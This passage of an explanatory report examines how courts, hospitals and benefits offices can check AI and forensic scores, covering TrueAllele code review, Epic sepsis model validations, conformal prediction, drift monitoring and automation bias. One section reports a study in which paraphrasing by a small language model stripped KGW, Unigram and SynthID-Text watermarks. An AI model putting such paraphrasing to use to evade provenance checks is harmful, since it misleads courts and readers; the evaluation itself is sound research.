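Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert inspect the code, monitored by a company representative and video cameras. The expert could take notes only by hand and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach of the terms. The company later relaxed some terms but kept most of them. Perlin said the program had about 170,000 lines, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour, and argued that the code was immaterial to the case.

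The court ordered access to the code, design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Other defendants do not get the same access automatically. Each must show a particular need, and the judge considers the expert support for the request, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and any other special circumstances of the case.

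Much of the court's reasoning depended on faults in two other programs. The first was FST, developed by New York City's medical examiner. Outsiders who read its code found that it could drop some DNA locations from the calculation with no warning to the user. The program had been through validation studies, although this function may have been added after one of them. New York prosecutors had used its results in thousands of cases before the medical examiner began phasing it out.

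The second example, STRmix, is weaker. The court wrote that independent analysts reading the code had uncovered false results in 60 cases. But in a footnote it cites a newspaper report that the original and corrected likelihood ratios appeared to be the same. According to a brief from two software experts, however, 24 cases needed new ratios. Elsewhere the court accepts that testing, not reading the code, first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) replied within two weeks that some statements about its software were incorrect. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that the prosecutors also argued that the opinion relied on incorrect information.

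The FST case is good evidence that reading code can reveal a fault that validation missed. The STRmix case shows that ordinary testing can also find coding errors. Code review and testing are therefore both needed, but an error rate has to come from testing.

Courts still admitted evidence from such software after *Pickett*. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a decision to exclude STRmix results and did not require separate error rates for different kinds of mixture (Afroze, *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, 2026). A New Jersey Superior Court judge refused to exclude STRmix evidence in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025). But a federal judge in California excluded a STRmix result in *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) because the mixture might have had six or more contributors, according to Criminal Legal News.

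A reader would learn much less from a language model's code than from TrueAllele's, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its training. But the program that turns the model's output into "92% confident" may be short, and an expert could check how it groups answers, which ones it discards and how it converts the result into a percentage. A hospital could reasonably ask to inspect that program even if the vendor refused to disclose the model.

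It also matters which version was reviewed. One group that filed a brief in Pickett's appeal noted that every validation study was older than the version of TrueAllele used in the case. AI products usually change much faster than TrueAllele, so a journal article may describe a system that is no longer sold.

### AI watermarks: published but not ready for court

Some AI systems watermark their text with a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. In the KGW method, for example, each token determines which possible next tokens count as "green", and the model slightly favours the green ones. A detector then checks whether the text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

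In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested the published watermarking methods KGW, Unigram and SynthID-Text. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, then had a small language model reword them while keeping the meaning close to the original.

| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts detected before rewording | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
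| Reworded versions of detected texts that lost the watermark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Reworded human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |

All three methods passed on testability and peer review but failed on error rates and controlling standards. They passed only partly on general acceptance, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners do not. Tamim and Khan could measure error rates in their experiment, but the rates depended so much on the set-up and on any rewording that an expert could not apply them to a particular document in court.

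Some of the figures are less reliable than they appear. The 100 reworded KGW texts came from only nine originals, and the 41 Unigram texts from five. All 24 SynthID-Text misses were "uncertain" results, so the 80% miss rate counts abstentions as errors. The texts were only 50 tokens long, and longer ones would give a detector more evidence. The researchers tested the published SynthID-Text method using an open-source version, so they did not audit Google's own product.

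The loss of a watermark after rewording also does not always matter in court. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who rewords a prosecutor's document until the detector no longer flags it. That would not show that the detector was wrong about the original. For a positive result, the important figure is how often the detector flags human writing, which was 5.4% for SynthID-Text and zero in this test for the other two. The rewording results matter more when somebody argues that a human wrote a text because it has no watermark, an argument that is very weak on these figures.

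The researchers also gave each method a score out of 60, with 40 as the pass mark. Unigram scored exactly 40 despite missing 25 of its 30 watermarked texts. Good marks for documentation or efficiency can offset a serious failure in a total like this, so an agency that scores products this way should also set limits on the errors that matter most.

### Whose acceptance counts

General acceptance is the last of the Daubert factors and the whole of the Frye test. It requires a field whose members can accept or reject the method. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) argues that forensic AI has no single field with a professional consensus. In Pickett, the Appellate Division treated computer science as one of several relevant fields, so approval from DNA analysts alone was not enough.

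Reviewing a hospital's confidence score also takes several kinds of expertise. Clinicians can judge whether the answers are right and which mistakes would harm patients, but may know little about how the system produces the score. Machine-learning researchers understand the method and its usual failures, but may have seen it work only on benchmark questions. Statisticians can judge whether the test was large enough and the sample representative. The vendor's engineers know the product best, but they also have the most to gain from its acceptance. New York's highest court addressed a similar conflict of interest in 2020, when it held that FST needed support from scientists "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

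A hospital's experts do not need to agree on everything, but it would be a bad sign if the clinicians liked a confidence score and the statisticians thought its error rate had no sound basis.

Judges often treat wide use as evidence of reliability. STRmix's makers describe a New York decision in which the judge noted that more than 40 US laboratories and at least 13 other countries used the software, and that more than 90 peer-reviewed articles had examined it or its principles. The judge also accepted that there might be gaps in knowledge about its reliability.

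Experience from many laboratories can be useful if they look for errors and publish them. Otherwise, a bad method can stay in use for years. In 2015, Texas prosecutors asked laboratories to recalculate some DNA-mixture statistics with the method that was common before the new software. In one case the figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. The state laboratory system listed more than 24,000 mixture cases from 1999 to 2015 for possible review, as PCAST recounts. The figures changed because of how laboratories had been applying the method, and existing guidelines had not clearly specified how to apply it.

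The number of court rulings in favour of a tool can overstate the evidence for it, because ten judges may rely on the same two studies. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility* lists rulings in the software's favour as recent as July 2025. A vendor's list of hospital customers has the same weakness unless some of those hospitals ran their own tests.

### Standards for reporting uncertainty

Technical standards could give these different experts something to agree on. So far, the main ones set out what developers should measure and report. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should report how they assessed performance, including discrimination and calibration. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends this guidance to language models in healthcare. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers ways to measure how well machine-learning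 systems sort cases into categories.

A study can follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still describe a poor confidence score. As of late 2026, there appears to be no generally accepted standard for how often an answer marked "92% confident" may be wrong before a doctor or benefits officer should stop relying on it. A single error limit would probably make little sense, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a misspelled street name. A standard format for reporting the error rate, the number of test cases and the software version would be more practical.

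DNA software had a similar gap. The defence expert in Pickett's case said no formal standards existed specifically for developing and validating such programs, though general software-engineering standards could be used. The main US working group on DNA methods called for testing in its guidelines, but not for code review. According to Singh and Devi, a 2023 statutory code in the United Kingdom requires forensic providers to show that their methods are valid and to keep records that let others reproduce the work. A court can check whether providers have met a duty like that even before specialists agree on the best method.

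### Trade secrets and ways to allow access

Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors could profit from TrueAllele's code. A maker of fraud-detection software might also worry that dishonest claimants would learn how to avoid a low score. But a person facing prison or the loss of benefits has a strong interest in knowing whether the score is right, and vendors can provide much of the useful evidence without disclosing it to competitors.

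A protective order suits a dispute over one decision. The defence in Pickett's case proposed letting its expert run necessary software and copy relevant lines of code into a report. The proposal would exclude anyone with a commercial interest in a competing product and keep the material under seal. New Jersey's Attorney General, who supported the prosecution in a separate brief, conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the State. But a sealed finding may not reach the next defendant, or a hospital that uses the same product, and few benefits claimants could pay for such an inspection.

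Research licences can inform more people, because researchers may test a product on thousands of cases and publish the results. Their value depends on who can get one, which judges should consider under the note to proposed Rule 707, and on whether the vendor can block publication. If it can, the published studies may be unusually favourable. Cybergenetics lets people test TrueAllele online without buying it, which helps them measure errors but does not reveal the code.

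An outside body can test a product without learning the vendor's secrets by sending the system a set of cases, withholding the correct answers and comparing them with the scores. Canada already requires peer review for some federal decision systems. But a tester needs some independence from its customers. The president of a company that sells proficiency tests to forensic laboratories told PCAST that the field prefers easy tests and that the company could lose business by making them harder. An AI vendor that pays for its own audit may also prefer an easy test.

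For most purchases, an audit of the current version on cases like the buyer's own is probably more useful than access to the code. The audit measures how often the score is wrong, and the vendor has little reason to refuse it. Code inspection becomes more important when the audit finds errors that nobody can explain, or when a court might rely on the score to convict someone. In those situations, a protective order can usually address the vendor's concerns, and if the vendor still refuses, that is a good reason to give the score little weight.

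## Checking that test results hold for the cases at hand

Even a good audit shows only how a score performed on the audited cases. Rule 702 requires an expert to use a reliable method and to apply it reliably to the facts. The rules committee's 2000 note quotes an appeals court's view that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the expert changed a good method or merely misapplied it.

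A judge can check this by looking at how a method performs on an easier question, as in Kumho Tire. The conclusion of Carlson, a tire expert, depended on small differences in tread wear, but he could not say whether the tire had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the trial judge could reasonably doubt that the same inspection was precise enough to reveal misuse. A hospital could likewise test a system on some easy local questions before trusting its scores on hard ones.

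The main threat to a confidence score's reliability is distribution shift. For example, a benefits office may get more of the claims its tool handles badly, or a type of claim the test did not include. A new law may also change the right answer to a familiar claim.

### When more of the outputs are wrong

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Officers review the flagged outputs, and the office accepts the rest. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs when 5%, 20% or 40% of them are wrong.

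| Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | Right outputs flagged | Right outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 10 of 865, or 1.2% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 | 40 of 760, or 5.3% |
| 400 | 320 | 80 | 60 | 540 | 80 of 620, or 12.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but an accepted output is about eleven times as likely to be wrong in the last row as in the top one. A vendor that ran its test where 5% of outputs were wrong could truthfully advertise the 1.2% error rate for accepted outputs. Flags are also less reliable when fewer outputs are wrong. With 50 wrong outputs, 40 of the 135 flags (30%) are correct, compared with 320 of 380 (84%) when there are 400.

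Calibration also depends on the share of outputs that are wrong. Suppose the scores are calibrated in an office where 20% of outputs are wrong. The odds that an output is right are 4 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 for outputs that score 0.9, so a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 2.25. In an office where 40% of outputs are wrong, the overall odds are only 1.5 to 1. If a score of 0.9 still multiplies the odds by 2.25, they rise to 3.375 to 1, a probability of about 77%, but the screen still displays 0.9.

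This calculation assumes that right outputs get the same spread of scores in both offices, and that wrong outputs do too. If the harder claims also lead to more plausible mistakes, the real figure could be below 77%. An office therefore needs to label a random sample of its own outputs, whatever their scores, before it relies on anyone else's error rate.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The score estimates the risk of a future illness rather than the chance that an answer is correct, but hospitals face the same problem of relying on a developer's test.

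Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but detected only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

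Much of the gap came from what each side counted as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

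Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, whereas doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

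A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms but missed even more of the sepsis cases. The threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, but if each hospital has to tune the model, it can't assume that the developer's figures apply there.

Timing also mattered. A later study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model's scores partly reflected doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments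 they ordered. If so, some accurate scores may have come too late to help.

The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites an investigation by the news site STAT that found a significant drop in performance over time. But in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, in which the warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

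Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. They compared the systems using, for each one, the score threshold that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

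| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, and its AUROC was close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions, since its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 before they had ordered cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test. But a threshold from one hospital could be badly wrong in another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but more false alarms for each true alarm than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer among its patients (1.8% against 6.4%).

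The figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that saw only the 0.82 might not realise that the model had no usable score for them.

### Testing on local cases before use

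In a silent test, a system scores every real case but staff do not see the scores, so a hospital can check the system without affecting anyone's care. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, silently tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters from 2023 and tested it on 198,494 from 2024.

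The model's AUROC was 0.94 with a definition of sepsis based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 with the definition most common in research and 0.85 with one that the CDC uses for surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The hospital therefore had to choose a definition before it could say how well the model worked. The scores were also not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

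The overall AUROC also obscured weaker performance among patients admitted from the emergency department. With the research definition, it was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for this group. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients were probably easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. A benefits office could make the same mistake by including thousands of simple renewals when testing a tool meant for disputed claims.

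A local test should also count cases the way staff will encounter them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and from the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one.

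They then looked at the scores hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing repeat alerts is a common way to spare staff, but an early false alert could then block a later true one. When they simulated silencing repeats for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

Wong and colleagues found higher figures for individual predictions, from 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period. Their hospitals had tuned the model locally, and the researchers combined the predictions differently, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. A nurse who must respond to each alert would still learn more from either set of figures than from the per-patient AUROC.

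A benefits office should test its tool on recent claims, using the kinds of documents the tool will receive in practice. It should then check any threshold it chooses against new claims.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses local test cases to provide a more formal guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. For a benefit claim, a tool might divide its confidence among three possible answers: full benefit, partial benefit and refusal.

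1. The office collects 99 recent claims that played no part in the tool's training, and officers establish the right decision for each.
2. For each claim, the office subtracts the tool's confidence in the right decision from 1. A high result means that the tool gave the right decision little confidence.
3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Say this is 0.85.
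4. For a new claim, it does the same subtraction for all three decisions and keeps those with a result of 0.85 or less.

If the tool gives a new claim scores of 0.70 for full benefit, 0.20 for partial benefit and 0.10 for refusal, subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90. The set contains full and partial benefit, and an officer chooses between them.

The cut-off is the 90th result because the new claim brings the total to 100. If the new claim resembles the other 99, its result for the right decision is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For other numbers of cases, the office adds one to the number, multiplies by the target and rounds up. The method works even if the tool's confidence scores are badly calibrated, although a poor tool will produce larger and less useful sets. The method is harder to apply to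 a chatbot's free text, where there is no short list of possible answers.

The 90% is an average over many new claims and many possible groups of 99. With any one group, the real coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%. Using 999 claims would narrow this range to about 88% to 92%.

Average coverage can also meet the target while some people have poor coverage. If coverage is 95% for 800 claimants and 70% for another 200 with translated documents, the total is 760 + 140 = 900 out of 1,000, the guaranteed 90%. The office could calculate a separate cut-off for the second group if it had enough labelled claims from them, but no version of this method guarantees 90% coverage for each individual.

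A similar problem affects the claims that an office would most like to automate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain all three possible decisions, so they always include the right one, and the other 500 contain just one decision, which is right 400 times. Coverage is again 90%, but if the office automatically accepts every set with one decision, 20% of its automatic decisions will be wrong.

The guarantee also no longer holds after a distribution shift, when new claims stop resembling the 99 used to set the cut-off. A change in the law could make many prediction sets wrong without making them larger, so officers would have no warning. The office would need to set a new cut-off using claims decided under the new law.

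### Changes that call for a new test

An office should decide before launch which changes will make its old results invalid, much as the FDA's change-control plans for medical devices settle some updates in advance. A reasonable starting point would be:

| What changes | What the old results no longer show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its numerical precision | Accuracy, calibration and the right threshold | Repeat the full test |
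| The prompt, including how it asks for confidence | The same | Repeat the full test |
| The source documents or the search program | How often the tool finds the right passage | Test claims that depend on those documents |
| The population or type of document | Error rates for the new cases | Label a sample of the new cases |
| A law or medical guideline | Which answers are right | Correct the labels, then test again |
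| Only the threshold | The error rate among accepted outputs | Recalculate it from the existing labels |

Changes to source documents are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Perrier divides a system's errors into errors in finding information, writing the answer and checking it. If the error rates for these steps are 5%, 4% and 3%, and the errors are independent, the total error rate is 1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97), or about 11.5%. If a new search index raises the share of failed searches to 15%, the total rises to about 21%. Errors at different steps may well be related, so the office should measure the total directly if it can.

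A vendor may also update a hosted model without telling its customers. To catch this, the office can run the same 200 stored files through the system every week. It should run them ten times before launch to measure how much the scores normally vary. If 117 to 123 files scored at least 0.9 in each of those runs, and 141 do one week, something in the system has changed. This check needs no new labels, but it cannot show whether the change made the scores better or worse.

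The office should track the scores of incoming claims, because rescoring stored files cannot detect a change in the caseload. If the share of incoming claims scoring at least 0.9 falls from 60% to 45% while the stored files score as before, the claims themselves have probably changed. A new law might not affect either set of scores, since the tool could keep giving the same answers with the same confidence. The office would need fresh labels to discover that those answers were now wrong.

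Dutta and colleagues checked their model's AUROC every week and found no drift in almost six months. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so an office also needs to check calibration regularly.

### When feedback is incomplete

Most offices will get their fresh labels from the cases that officers review anyway, which can be very misleading because those cases exclude the answers accepted without review. In the earlier example of a benefits tool tested on 1,000 claims, 600 answers scored 0.9 or above and were accepted, and 60 of them were wrong. Officers reviewed the other 400 and found 165 mistakes. If a new application form doubled the mistakes among the accepted answers to 120, officers might still find 165 mistakes in their 400 claims and conclude that nothing had changed.

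Appeals fill only part of the gap, since people who wrongly receive a benefit have little reason to complain. The office also needs to review a random sample of accepted answers. Suppose it accepts 6,000 answers a quarter, checks 200 and investigates if at least 30 are wrong. If the true error rate is still 10%, it will investigate needlessly about 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20%, it will investigate about 97% of the time. To estimate its total number of mistakes, the office should count each sampled answer 30 times, because it represents 30 accepted ones.

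Scores that predict future events are also hard to check because people act on them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts and so appear wrong. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without a warning. The model issues alerts for 100 patients, including 40 of the 50, and treatment prevents 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. The records then show 20 deteriorations after an alert and 10 without one.

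| | What the records show | Without the extra treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by deterioration | 20 of 100, or 20% | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Deteriorations that had an alert | 20 of 30, or 67% | 40 of 50, or 80% |

A hospital that judged a model only by its records might abandon one that was saving lives, because treatment prevents some of the events the model predicts. The hospital could withhold the scores for some randomly chosen patients and compare outcomes, but that becomes hard to justify once staff depend on the warnings. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and adding them back. Their method recovered the true figures in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of the treatment's effect and works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient.

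The bias can also go the other way. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which could turn a false alarm into a recorded case. The researchers found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small in that study.

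A prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a patient whose chance of survival a model puts at 9%. Doctors reserve a heart-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not get it and dies. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts even lower survival for similar patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them accurately by risk after it is put into use.

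A benefits agency might use a score to predict whether a claimant will find work. If it denies training to people with low scores, their later unemployment is weak evidence that the scores were accurate, because the lack of training may have contributed to it. This problem matters less for a score on a factual answer, such as that the drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, because acting on the answer cannot change whether it was right.

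Routine retraining can therefore make a system worse. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates based on such data may remove useful signals from a model. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends setting limits in advance and, when a model crosses one, trying a simple correction to its scores before retraining it. A benefits office that found 30 mistakes among its 200 sampled answers could return to reviewing every claim while it looked for the cause. If the scores were merely too high, the office could use the random sample to correct them, then test the correction on new claims before accepting any answers automatically again.

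## How people act on a displayed score

Correcting the scores or sending claims back to officers helps only if the officers make good use of what they see. Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead officers to make worse decisions than they would if they saw no score.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms of it. A person may follow wrong advice despite knowing something that contradicts it, or may fail to act because the system gave no prompt.

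People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose half of all claims are valid, and an officer who has read a claimant's payslip thinks the claim is 80% likely to be valid. The tool's score, based on the same payslip, is also 80%. Because both estimates depend on the payslip, the chance is still about 80%, but the officer may now feel sure enough to skip a call to the employer. If the estimates had come from unrelated evidence, the odds would have been 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model in which AI help can make decisions worse when people treat overlapping information as independent.

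*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists saw precise AI probabilities, for example of pneumonia. The radiologists mistakenly ignored the overlap between these probabilities and their own information, and they also gave the AI's estimates too little weight. On average, the AI did not improve their performance.

### The two rates that matter

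A test of the person and the tool together has to measure how often people accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. Williams considers the second rate more important. Suppose a tool answers 200 yes-or-no claims, 160 correctly and 40 incorrectly, and officers decide each claim after seeing its answer. One group sees only the answers, and another also sees the scores.

| Screen | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Final decisions right |
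|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 144 of 160 (90%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 164 (82%) |
| Answer and score | 156 of 160 (97.5%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 168 (84%) |

The score raises overall accuracy, but officers miss 28 wrong answers instead of 20. If the tool got 80 of the 200 claims wrong and both rates stayed the same, the score would lower accuracy from 74% to 70.5%. Which screen is better therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

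*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version of the two rates, counting only cases where the advice could change the result. In the experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI system's answers with the sources it cited and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong.

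Both rates varied greatly with whether the physicians thought the cited sources supported the advice. They adopted correct advice in 77% of cases where they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% where they thought none did. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the advice, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. A link to a drug's label beside a score of "92% confident" might have a similar effect. However, the physicians judged the sources themselves, and those already persuaded by a wrong answer may have been more likely to think its sources supported it.

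### Clinicians given wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested numerical scores on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. One group saw every score. The researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones from the second group, which instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions hidden from the second group, about 89% of which were wrong.

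| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Treatments given when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The clinicians were 12 percentage points less accurate when they saw the scores. Hiding the scores reduced this loss to 7 points, which could be due to chance, but the clinicians still missed significantly more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The researchers could also hide every error because they knew the diagnoses, whereas a threshold on a real score would let some errors through.

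When the tool abstained, the clinicians in this trial decided differently than they did without AI. The same could happen with any system that abstains, including one that passes claims to officers. Most of the change came from the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for the 78 who had used one. The group that had used one also included more physicians and older clinicians, so prior use may not explain the difference.

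Training does not remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions for half of the physicians and added none for the other half. The physicians given the added errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20 points, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Both groups had access to the tool, so the difference measures the effect of bad advice rather than the effect of access.

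*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

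Professionals can also rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who had first got a case wrong switched to the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time, though they kept their own right answers in 86% of cases where the AI was wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped 50 physicians diagnose written cases. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (figures from *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*).

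### Numbers, hedges and no score

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three kinds of uncertainty score with no score. Each of 192 people without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Final accuracy |
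|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 45% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| A score for each word | 89% | 43% | 65% |

None of the scores improved accuracy. People who saw a score for each word agreed with the AI significantly more often overall. Those who saw a score for each step checked less themselves. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers used common scoring methods, which often give scores that are too high, and did not choose them for accuracy. The results are therefore a reason for caution about typical scores, but they might not apply to a score that had passed a good local test.

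Without a score, people have to judge an answer by how it reads, and they do this badly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' usual explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

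The researchers also had the models begin some explanations with a hedge such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". People adjusted their estimates accordingly. When the hedge matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and had better discrimination.

But matching the hedges did not help people answer more questions correctly, probably because they knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, and the model's was right 39% of the time. Neither experiment compared a number with a verbal hedge of the same strength, so they do not show whether numbers or verbal hedges work better.

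### When a score helps

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people performed significantly better when they could see the AI's confidence levels, but asking them for feedback made no significant difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that results vary so much between experiments because a confidence score can guide people only if it discriminates well between correct and incorrect answers.

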